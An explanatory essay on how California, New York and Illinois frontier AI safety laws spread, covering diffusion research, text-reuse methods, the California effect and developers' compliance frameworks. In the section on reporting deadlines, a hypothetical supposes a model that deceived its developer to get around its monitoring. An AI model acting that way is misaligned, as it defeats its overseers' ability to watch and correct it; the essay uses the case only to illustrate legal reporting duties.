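# How state AI laws spread: California, policy diffusion and the rules for frontier AI

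## Three state laws on frontier AI and what diffusion means

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choices influence the later choices of others. In the United States, this usually means that states copy or adapt a law that began in another state, as happened with state lotteries and indoor smoking bans. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law regulating the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The three laws share most of their definitions, and Congress has passed no comparable statute. Political scientists have studied how policies spread between states for more than fifty years, and their work offers some guide to whether more states will follow and what they will copy.

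### What the three laws regulate

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The laws in all three states define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that learns from a broad data set and that people can adapt to many different tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A processor that performed a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Only a few companies may meet both thresholds today, according to *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a briefing by the accounting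 firm KPMG, though the number could rise quickly by 2030. The thresholds measure training computation and company revenue, which are rough indicators of danger. California's statute directs the state's Department of Technology to reconsider them every year.

In all three states, the main duty of a large frontier developer is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the risk it finds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as the release of a biological weapon. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to a state agency. The state attorney general enforces these duties in court, with penalties of up to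 $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The developer, rather than any official, sets the thresholds for how much risk a model may pose, and the attorney general can sue if it departs from them. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report a danger or a breach. New York's law does not, although an early version of the bill, which is still on the New York State Senate's website, did.

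California was the first of the three states to enact a law, on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. He signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, as the state senate's release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), confirms, though KPMG gives 16 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) records that she signed amendments replacing the act's entire text on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit by an independent third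 party. KPMG dates the signing to 6 July 2026 and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) to 7 July. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its framework and audit duties until 2028.

### Why a state can reach firms elsewhere, and how Washington can stop it

A state may regulate an out-of-state company that does business within its borders. An Ohio toy maker, for example, has to follow Oregon's product rules for the toys it sells in Oregon. The New York State Senate's official text of the amended RAISE Act applies the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it covers a San Francisco developer whose chatbot New Yorkers use.

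The Constitution limits this power by giving Congress authority over trade between states. Courts infer from this that a state may not favour its own firms over outsiders, or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. The limit is fairly loose, though. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

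Federal law is the more serious threat to a state rule. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. The form preemption takes matters a great deal for diffusion.

Floor preemption overrides only weaker state rules. The federal minimum wage works this way: states can't let most employers pay less, but they can require them to pay more. Ceiling preemption also overrides stricter rules. Federal law on nutrition labels, for example, stops states from requiring a different panel on packaged food, even a more informative one. States can keep copying and outdoing one another above a federal floor, but a ceiling ends that process. California has imposed its own ceiling on its cities and counties. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk (*California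 SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation).

Under all three state laws, the state agency can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that meets the federal rule then satisfies the state one. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the California and New York laws could be among them. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress has authorised, or a court ruling that the state law is invalid.

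### Four ways a policy travels

The modern study of policy diffusion in the American states begins with political scientist Jack Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), which collected the adoption dates of 88 policies and scored each state by how early it tended to act. Walker counted a policy as an innovation if it was new to the state that adopted it, however old it was elsewhere. New York, Massachusetts and California scored highest and Mississippi lowest, and larger, richer states generally moved sooner. Walker argued that officials with little time and limited information borrow solutions from similar states that have already dealt with the problem. He thought states mostly looked to leaders in their own region, but that national professional networks were weakening this tendency.

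Later researchers asked why officials borrow policies. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) distinguished four mechanisms that have since become standard.

- Learning: officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere. A legislature sees that fewer teenagers died on the roads in a state that phased in full driving licences, and it passes the same rule.
- Economic competition: officials fear losing money or business to a neighbour. A state starts a lottery because its residents have been driving over the border to buy tickets.
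- Imitation: officials copy another government because of who it is. A small town bans plastic bags because the big city nearby did, without asking whether the litter went down.
- Coercion: a more powerful government applies pressure. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold part of the highway money of any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied.

Shipan and Volden tested these four mechanisms on the smoking restrictions that the 675 largest American cities adopted between 1975 and 2000, and found signs of all four. The effect of imitation faded fastest. Smaller cities were more likely to copy larger ones and more sensitive to what their neighbours did. City smoking rules are quite different from AI law, and a real case usually mixes several mechanisms, so it is better to ask how far the evidence supports each mechanism than to assign each law to just one.

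New York and Illinois acted too early to have learned much about whether California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes anyone safer. City & State (2025), a magazine on New York politics, reported that Hochul opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with a proposal almost identical in wording to SB 53. That was in 2025, before California's law took effect. When Illinois acted in July 2026, California's first yearly summary of incident reports was still six months away. The two states could learn about the politics, namely which version of the idea a governor would sign and the large developers would tolerate.

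People often call the states "laboratories of democracy", an image that goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis in 1932. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies the image to these laws. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what the industry already does, became law. This helps show which bills can pass, but testing policy in Brandeis's sense also requires results from laws in operation, and there are hardly any yet.

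### The S-shaped curve

If one plots the number of states that have adopted a successful policy against time, the line often looks like a stretched letter S. A few states act early, then many act within a short period, and then the last reluctant ones trickle in. Virginia Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, explained the shape with a simple model of contact between states. Let *A* be the number of states that already have the policy, *L* the number that will ever adopt it, and *b* a constant for how readily one state persuades another. Then

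new adoptions next year = *b* × *A* × (*L* − *A*).

Adoption starts slowly because there are few adopters to learn from, and slows again at the end because few states are left to persuade. With *L* at 50 and *b* at 0.01, three adopters produce between one and two new ones in the following year, 25 adopters produce about six, and 45 produce about two.

The curve alone does not show that states influenced each other. States acting independently could produce the same shape if a new problem reached them at different times, or if Congress offered all of them money for the same reform. The curve is also of little use for early forecasts, because *L* is unknown until the curve begins to flatten. Three adoptions in ten months are equally consistent with a policy that eventually reaches all 50 states and one that stops at five.

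A count of adoptions also leaves out what each state adopted. New York's legislature passed its RAISE bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's enactment cannot explain that vote (though SB 53 had been before the California legislature since January, and SB 1047 was well known). The text now in New York's statute nevertheless comes largely from California's law, because Hochul based the rewrite on it. A data set that recorded only names and dates would make New York look like a follower of California. It would not show that New York decided separately to legislate and then took the content from California. In other cases, a state takes up another's idea but writes an entirely different law.

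### Spread, convergence and strengthening

Asking whether a law is spreading therefore involves three questions. Spread is how many states adopt a law on the subject, convergence is whether the texts become alike, and strengthening is whether later laws and amendments require more than what came before. A policy can do well on one and badly on another, as three invented examples show.

| Invented policy | States with a law after ten years | Average share of wording in common | Amendments that tightened / loosened the law |
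|---|---|---|---|
| Fences around garden pools | 42 | 85% | 1 / 9 |
| Registration of hobby drones | 40 | 15% | 14 / 2 |
| Storage of fireworks | 4 | 90% | 5 / 0 |

The pool-fence law has spread widely and its text is nearly uniform, but legislators have been weakening it almost everywhere. Drone registration has spread just as far and become stricter, but a nationwide seller faces 40 different laws. The fireworks rule is uniform and getting stricter in four states, but the other 46 don't have it.

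Three of the 50 states have frontier AI laws, and similar bills were before the legislatures of Michigan and Massachusetts in mid-2026, according to CSIS. The three laws are closely alike. Whether they are getting stricter depends on which text they are compared with. New York's law is stricter than California's, on which it was modeled, because it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. But it is much weaker than an early version of New York's own bill, which set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law that replaced that version caps them at $1 million and $3 million.

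## How researchers detect copying between states

Political scientists rarely see a legislator copy a law, so they infer copying from records. Some use adoption dates to test whether a state became more likely to adopt a policy once its neighbours or peers had, which mainly helps show whether the policy spreads. Others compare the wording of bills by computer and treat shared passages, or text reuse, as evidence of copying. This method mainly helps show whether the texts converge.

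### Event-history analysis

Until 1990 most researchers explained a state's adoption of a policy either by its own wealth and politics or by the example of nearby states. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, combined the two explanations in one statistical model. Their method was event-history analysis, which researchers in other fields had already used to study deaths, bankruptcies and job changes.

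The method starts from the risk set, the states that could still adopt the policy in a given year. Berry and Berry's study of state lotteries begins in 1964, when New Hampshire adopted the first one of the modern period. Each state has one row of data for every year through the year it adopts, so New Hampshire has a single row. A state that still had no lottery in 1986, when the data end, has a row for every year. Each row records whether the state adopted a lottery that year, its finances and politics, and how many of its neighbours already had a lottery.

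From these rows the researcher estimates the hazard, which is the probability that a state adopts in a given year if it has not adopted before. A common formula is

*h* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bX* + *cN*))).

*N* is the share of the state's neighbours or peers that have adopted, and *X* stands for the state's own characteristics, such as income. The constant *a* sets how likely adoption is when *X* and *N* are both zero, while *b* and *c* measure how much *X* and *N* matter. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the record of adoptions. The exponential function is written as exp, and the formula keeps *h* between 0 and 1 whatever the inputs. Berry and Berry used a very similar curve, called a probit, and counted adopting neighbours instead of taking their share. When they tried the share, they got much the same result.

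Suppose that *a* is −4, *c* is 3 and *X* is zero. A state with no adopting neighbours then has a hazard of 1.8% a year. If half of its neighbours have adopted, the hazard is 7.6%. The chance that it adopts within five years is 1 − (1 − *h*)⁵, which is 8.7% in the first case and about 33% in the second. Even with influence this strong, about two-thirds of states in the second case would not adopt within five years, so a few holdouts are poor evidence that a policy isn't spreading.

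Berry and Berry found that neighbours mattered for lotteries. In an election year, with the state's budget in poor shape, their model gave a state a 2.1% chance of adopting a lottery if no neighbour had one and a 30% chance if six did. In the year after an election, with average finances, six neighbours raised the chance only from 0.1% to 6.5%. They concluded that neighbours have more influence when conditions at home already favour a lottery. But their equation has no separate term for that combination, and the shape of the curve alone produces much of the pattern. In the invented example, suppose the state's own characteristics raise *a* + *bX* from −4 to −2. Having half the neighbours adopt now raises the hazard from 12% to 38%, a gain of 26 points instead of 6, although *c* has not changed.

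Including both kinds of cause in one equation also helps researchers avoid mistaking similar conditions for copying. Neighbouring states tend to resemble each other, and the same recession may push two of them towards a lottery in the same year. If these similarities fully explained the pattern, the estimate of *c* should fall to nearly zero once the equation includes each state's finances, income and religion. In the lottery study it did not, but this check accounts only for the traits that researchers measured.

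A single policy yields few adoptions to study, so later researchers have turned to two other designs. A pooled analysis combines many policies in one data set and estimates a common effect of neighbours. This assumes that influence works in roughly the same way for, say, seat belts and school vouchers. In a dyadic analysis, each row is a pair of states in a given year, and the outcome is whether one state moved its policy closer to the other's. This design can show which states a state follows, as well as whether it follows any. Craig Volden used it in 2006 to study state children's health insurance programmes, after scoring each programme on six characteristics. The results can mislead when every state is expanding a programme, because the late movers then get closer to the early ones whether or not they are paying attention to them.

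In *Persistent Policy Pathways* (2015), Bruce Desmarais, Jeffrey Harden and Frederick Boehmke inferred a network of influence from the order in which states had adopted more than 100 policies. Oregon might adopt one policy soon after California by chance, but if it does so repeatedly, across unrelated policies, their algorithm draws a tie from California to Oregon. The algorithm stops adding ties when another would explain little more of the adoption record. A tie means that one state has often followed another over the preceding 35 years. It doesn't show why the state followed, or whether that state will follow on the next policy.

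### Text reuse

All of these methods treat adoption as a date, but New York's frontier AI law showed that a date reveals little about where a law's content came from. To trace the content, researchers study the text of the bills.

The simplest technique is to count the n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that two bills share. If one bill said "The developer shall publish a safety framework every year" and another changed "a" to "its", each nine-word sentence would contain seven three-word n-grams, and four would match. Each would also contain five five-word n-grams, but none would match, because every run of five includes the changed word in the middle. Long matching n-grams are good evidence of copying, but drafters can easily break them. John Wilkerson and colleagues, who traced ideas through bills in Congress, compared two bills closely only if they shared at least five ten-word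 n-grams.

Alignment copes better with small edits. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, compared state bills with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which two biologists devised in 1981 to match genetic sequences. The algorithm rewards each matching word, subtracts points for a mismatch or for a gap where one text has an extra word, and finds the pair of passages with the highest total. The researcher sets the three values. With 2 points for a match and a penalty of 1 for a mismatch or a gap, the computer builds a grid with the words of one bill down the side and those of the other along the top. It fills each cell with the largest of four numbers:

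- zero
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 2 if the two words match or minus 1 if they don't
- the cell above, minus 1
- the cell to the left, minus 1.

The highest number in the grid marks the end of the best match, and tracing the path back to a zero finds its beginning. The zero option makes the alignment local, meaning that a match can begin anywhere and unrelated text earlier in the bill doesn't count against it.

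Linder and colleagues illustrate the problem with bills from Alaska and North Carolina, each of which would join its state to a compact for a balanced federal budget. Scored by hand with the values above, the openings of the two bills align as follows.

| Alaska | North Carolina | Result | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is amended by adding | is amended by adding | 4 matches | +8 | 8 |
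| (none) | a | gap | −1 | 7 |
| new | new | match | +2 | 9 |
| sections | article | mismatch | −1 | 8 |
| to read article | to read article | 3 matches | +6 | 14 |
| 6 | 80 | mismatch | −1 | 13 |
| compact for a balanced budget | compact for a balanced budget | 5 matches | +10 | 23 |

The longest perfect match, the name of the compact, scores only 10. The algorithm reaches 23 by accepting one gap and two mismatches. It doesn't extend the match to the left, where Alaska's bill cites a section and North Carolina's cites a chapter, because those words would lower the score.

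The example also shows a problem with the method. Eight of the 13 matching words are boilerplate, the stock phrases that drafters use to amend any statute, and they tell us nothing about balanced budgets. Wilkerson and colleagues had people label such passages by hand and trained a model to throw them out. Linder and colleagues instead compared the vocabulary of each alignment with that of 1,000 others picked at random, on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). They then computed

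adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to the 1,000).

A procedural passage with a raw score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.6 would score 40 after adjustment, while a clause on an unusual tax credit with the same raw score and a similarity of 0.1 would score 90.

Their collection held about 500,000 bills from 2008 to 2015, too many to compare every pair. They used a search engine to find the 500 bills most similar to each one and aligned only those, which still produced about 225 million alignments. Most were trivial. The median score was 18 on a scale they devised, and only about 1.3 million alignments scored above 100. A New Jersey bill and a North Carolina bill on tax credits for renewable energy scored 388, and both required taxpayers to spread the credit over five equal instalments. A Georgia bill with similar wording, which required four instalments, scored 110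 against the New Jersey bill.

Linder and colleagues checked in three ways whether high scores indicate similar policies. In one check, they tested whether the scores could pick out pairs of bills from the same table published by the National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan body that assists legislatures and groups bills by subject. Pairs with scores above 100 usually came from the same table, but the scores missed most of the pairs that shared a table. On a summary measure that runs from 0 to 1, alignment reached 0.17, slightly better than the 0.15 for a simple comparison of vocabulary, while random guessing reached 0.06.

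The second check used the network that Desmarais and his co-authors had inferred from adoption dates. Linked pairs of states had total alignment scores about 46% higher than unlinked pairs in one version of the model. This result is more persuasive because two different kinds of evidence agree. Finally, the researchers compared the ideology of the bills' sponsors. Ideological distance hardly affected the typical score, but sponsors were much closer together among the highest scores. High scores are therefore good evidence of shared content, but a low score is only weak evidence that two bills have nothing in common.

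One reason for the misses is paraphrase. Jiseon Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, point out that alignment also struggles when a drafter reorders the same provisions. They had people classify 4,721 pairs of subsections from bills in Congress, on a scale from identical to unrelated, and trained language models on the classified pairs. To guard against the opposite error, they told the coders to separate almost identical passages from identical ones, because changing one word, such as "tax credit" to "tax exemption", can produce a different policy.

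This second error matters more for the frontier AI laws. Suppose two states share a 100-word clause on reporting safety incidents, except that one gives developers "15 days" and the other "72 hours". With the scoring used above, a perfect match would earn 200 points and this one earns 194. The texts are nearly identical, but the second is about five times stricter on timing. Someone has to read the clauses to find out whether the law became stricter or looser as it spread.

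### What researchers have found in AI bills

Most state AI bills do not seem to be copied from other states. Eunji Emily Kim's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), compared the full text of over 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity she found was within a single state, where legislators reintroduced failed bills in later sessions or filed duplicates in the same session. Across states she found similar rhetoric but only limited reuse of text from one session to the next, which she interpreted as cautious or selective diffusion. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference summary from April 2026, describes a collection of the same size and period and adds that the text copied between states is mostly definitions.

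Definitions are also much of what California, New York and Illinois have in common. But the dissertation is dated August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, so its data can't include the rewritten RAISE Act or the Illinois law. Its finding describes what was normal for AI bills before the frontier laws, and the copying among the three states is unusual by comparison.

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) looked for copying from particular sources. They compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, with three model bills, which are drafts that an organisation writes for introduction in many legislatures. One reportedly came from Workday, a company that sells human resources software. The Lawyers' Committee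 for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) each wrote one of the others.

The team split each text into sentences, dropped those under ten words and measured how many insertions and deletions it would take to turn one sentence into another. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of 80% or better. Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee model, nine to Workday's and four to ALEC's, which is at most 25 of the 1,804 bills. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that the ACLU endorsed, follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the part on data security.

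Those 25 are a minimum, since the team searched for copying from only three sources and legislators could have copied from other bills. The count also depends on the threshold for a match. Reporters at *The Record* had identified six state bills that resembled Workday's draft in 2024. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of them, but a Connecticut bill fell short of their threshold, and they found one in Oklahoma that the reporters had not listed. Matches with the Workday draft fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025. The researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed, though a few months of data is too little to establish this.

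Other studies of AI bills focus on the politics. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined which states adopted AI laws between 2018 and 2022 and how legislators voted on them. States with rising unemployment or inflation were less likely to adopt these laws, and states under Democratic control were more likely to. In 32 final votes, which included over 1,700 individual votes, Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protect consumers, while support for bills meant to promote the industry showed no clear pattern. Votes on AI also became more partisan over the period. These laws and votes predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and many of the laws were about study committees or particular uses of AI.

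More recent work suggests that a state's wealth does not always help AI bills pass. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 386 bills tracked by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, up to October 2025, and found that richer and better-educated states had higher failure rates. Eunji Emily Kim likewise found that bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies, and more likely to pass if their sponsors were aligned with both the governor and the legislature. California, New York and Illinois have three of the five largest state economies, so on this evidence an individual AI bill had a better chance elsewhere. But these states introduce many AI bills, and each state needs to pass only one.

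### Limits with only three laws

Two states can share text because both took it from a third party. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) reports that West Virginia's and Utah's advice to schools shares wording with a sample document from TeachAI, an education initiative. Someone who compared only the two states might conclude that one had copied the other. The balanced-budget bills from Alaska and North Carolina probably also have a common source, since a compact between states works only if its members enact the same terms.

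In such cases small differences are more useful than the overall score. The definitions common to all three frontier laws can't show which text the Illinois drafters used. But Illinois and New York have the same maximum penalty for repeat violations, and it is higher than California's. This suggests that New York's law was a source for at least this clause, unless the same negotiators or companies proposed the figure in both states.

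California, New York and Illinois are all large and rich, and all had Democratic governors when they acted, so each might have regulated frontier developers without the others' example. Shared wording is better evidence of copying than dates are, because two legislatures may well decide separately to regulate the same companies but are very unlikely to write the same 40-word definition by chance.

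Event-history analysis can reveal almost nothing about the spread of the frontier laws so far, because too few states have adopted one. One row per state per year for 2025 and 2026 gives 98 rows and three adoptions, whereas the lottery study had 27 adopting states by 1986. A common rule of thumb, which statisticians dispute, calls for about ten events (here, adoptions) per explanatory factor. By that rule, three adoptions are too few to estimate the effect of even one factor.

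The usual choices in such a study would also miss the influence that journalists have documented. Berry and Berry counted only adoptions from earlier years. California and New York both acted in 2025, so New York would appear to have had no example to follow. Counting adoptions by neighbouring states would miss the influence too, because none of the three states borders another. A researcher could replace neighbours with peers, such as large states with Democratic governors, but anyone who picks that definition after seeing which states adopted is using the result to choose the measure meant to explain it.

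Michigan and Massachusetts, where similar bills were pending in mid-2026, each have an adopting neighbour on Berry and Berry's list of borders, which counts Michigan and Illinois as adjacent. With only two pending bills, this could easily be a coincidence. For now, the most direct evidence of copying comes from the drafts and from reporting on who proposed which text and when. City & State's account of the New York negotiations gives a source and a date, which hazard rates and alignment scores cannot provide.

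## How one large state's rule reaches firms nationwide

A state's rule can affect people in states that never passed it, which a count of statutes would miss. A company that has to meet California's standard for its customers there may find it simplest to meet that standard everywhere. At least two law firms think the frontier AI laws already work like this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national compliance standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework".

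### The California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the Berkeley political scientist David Vogel called this pattern the California effect, after the state's strict vehicle emission standards, which other states later adopted. He was responding to a common fear that governments compete for business by loosening their rules. This competition is known as the Delaware effect because so many companies incorporate in Delaware for its accommodating corporate law. Vogel argued that a large, rich market can instead raise standards. Firms must meet its rules to sell there, and once they have paid to comply, they gain if the same rules bind competitors that have not.

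Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, later asked why the European Union so often sets rules for firms worldwide when other big markets do not. *The Brussels Effect*, her 2012 article, which she expanded into a book in 2020, gives five conditions for this. The market has to be large enough that firms won't abandon it. The government needs regulatory capacity, meaning the staff and legal powers to write rules and punish breaches. It has to choose strict rules, since firms that already meet stricter ones elsewhere have nothing to change. The rules have to cover something that can't easily move away, as a bank's trading desk can to escape a tax. Food rules meet this condition because a company can't move the people who eat its food. Finally, the firm has to gain too little from making a separate version for the strict market to bother doing so.

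Bradford uses "de facto effect" for firms choosing to apply a strict rule everywhere and "de jure effect" for other governments enacting the rule themselves. Only enactment increases the number of states that have adopted the rule. If firms follow California's rule in Ohio without an Ohio law, Ohio's attorney general has nothing to enforce, and the firms could drop the practice there as soon as California repealed its law.

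### The firm's cost comparison

A firm facing one strict state can sell a strict version everywhere, make two versions, or leave that state. Let *U* be the number of units it sells nationwide each year, *s* the strict state's share of them, *c* the extra cost of making a unit to the strict standard, *D* the yearly cost of keeping two versions, and *p* the profit on a unit before the rule. If prices stay the same, the yearly costs are

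one strict version = *c* × *U*

two versions = *c* × *s* × *U* + *D*

leaving = *p* × *s* × *U*.

Suppose a company sells a million space heaters a year, 15% of them in the strict state, at a profit of $40 each. Making two versions would cost it $4 million a year. Its best choice depends on how much the strict standard adds to the cost of each heater.

| Extra cost per heater | One strict version | Two versions | Leaving | Cheapest |
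|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3.0 million | $4.45 million | $6.0 million | One strict version |
| $8 | $8.0 million | $5.2 million | $6.0 million | Two versions |
| $20 | $20.0 million | $7.0 million | $6.0 million | Leaving |

Firms sell the strict version nationwide only when the rule is fairly cheap to meet, in this case less than about $4.70 a heater. A very strict rule costs more to meet, so it can spread less widely than a moderate one.

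As more states adopt a rule, firms can start to follow it in states that haven't adopted it. At $8 a heater, the company makes two versions while the strict state has 15% of its sales. If more states copied the rule until they covered over half of the company's sales, a single strict version would become cheaper, and buyers in the remaining states would get it too.

### Bradford's conditions and frontier AI

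California, New York and Illinois together have about a fifth of the American population. Leaving those states would be harder for AI developers than that share suggests, because two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, have their headquarters in San Francisco. So the three states' market is probably large enough to make developers comply with their rules rather than leave.

Regulatory capacity is less certain. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, to receive incident reports. New York is placing a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The law, as published by the New York State Senate, lets that office write further rules and makes large developers cover its costs. The New York office's first yearly summary of incidents is due in 2028, and Illinois's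 by 2029, so for some time outsiders will have little evidence of how well the agencies do this work.

The rules are also not very strict. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. A company could break the rule and pay the penalty, though it would also face publicity from a lawsuit over safety.

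Buyers, by contrast, fit Bradford's condition well, because few people would move to another state to use a different chatbot. A developer could move its offices and data centres to Texas, but New York's law would still apply to any model it offered in New York.

Frontier AI fits this pattern best on the cost of splitting a product by state. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and serves it to users everywhere. It can't usefully protect a copy in California against theft while leaving an identical copy in Ohio exposed. Under the statute in AGORA, California requires a large developer to have a framework that applies to all its frontier models and to publish it on its website, where anyone can read it. The report that goes with each new model can be part of a system card, the document on testing and safety that developers already publish at release. In the heater example's terms,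 the extra cost per user (*c*) is close to zero, so even a small cost of splitting (*D*) makes one version cheaper.

### The shortest deadline

The deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents show what happens when strict states' rules differ. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three states' reporting duties will be in force, engineers discover from logs that a model deceived the company to get around its monitoring. Suppose also that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, so it counts as a critical safety incident in all three states.

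| State | The clock starts when the developer | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | discovers the incident | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |
| New York | determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |

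The Illinois wording comes from the engrossed version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text as one chamber passed it) on the Illinois General Assembly's website. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the final version has the 72-hour deadline. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

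The reporting periods may also start at different times. If the engineers suspected deception on Monday and confirmed it on Friday, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on Friday and had until 20 March to tell California. That argument would not help it in New York or Illinois if Monday's logs already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

The company will probably work to the 72-hour deadline for both states. Both require much the same facts (the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description), so a separate timetable for California would save almost nothing. New York's office may also pass reports to other government bodies, so if the company waited, California's officials could hear about the incident from New York first, though they would have no legal right to the developer's report before the fifteenth day.

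New York has about half of California's population, but the company would follow New York's 72-hour deadline even if the incident happened in Ohio. This works only because a report filed within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. If one state required a developer to publish a detail that another state required it to keep secret, no single document could satisfy both.

Illinois's yearly audit could have a similar effect outside the state. The auditor will check whether a large developer complies with the state's framework and transparency rules, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions. A company that uses one framework nationwide would in effect pay for an audit of its national practice, and people in every state could read the report.

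For now, it is only a prediction that firms will follow the shortest state reporting deadline nationwide, because only California's deadline is in effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises reports "within the required deadlines" but doesn't specify a number of hours.

### What the developers published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic describes it as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", so the company planned from the start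 to use it beyond California.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It serves as both the company's framework under California's law and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of its four risk categories is harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, which appears in the European code but not in California's definition of catastrophic risk. American readers can therefore now see material that OpenAI probably included because of the European code.

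Much of this practice is older than the laws. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on extreme risks, since 2023, and the company says its compliance framework largely reflects practices it has followed for years. OpenAI published the first version of its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Google DeepMind released its own that month, and Meta followed in February 2025. The California and New York legislatures both acknowledged in their statutes that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. They legislated because some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

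OpenAI took its definition of a catastrophe from California's law but kept its own tests for how close a model is to causing one. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer Frontier Governance Framework lowers this to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. These are California's figures, although the statute also counts serious injuries. The capability thresholds for cyberattacks hardly changed, with the upper two tiers repeating the old framework's "High" and "Critical" levels almost word for word.

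The laws also made some promises binding. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the attorney general can sue if the company doesn't follow its framework. Anthropic argues that this stops companies from quietly abandoning commitments as models improve or competition grows. The statute supports that claim, though Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has an interest in presenting the law as worthwhile.

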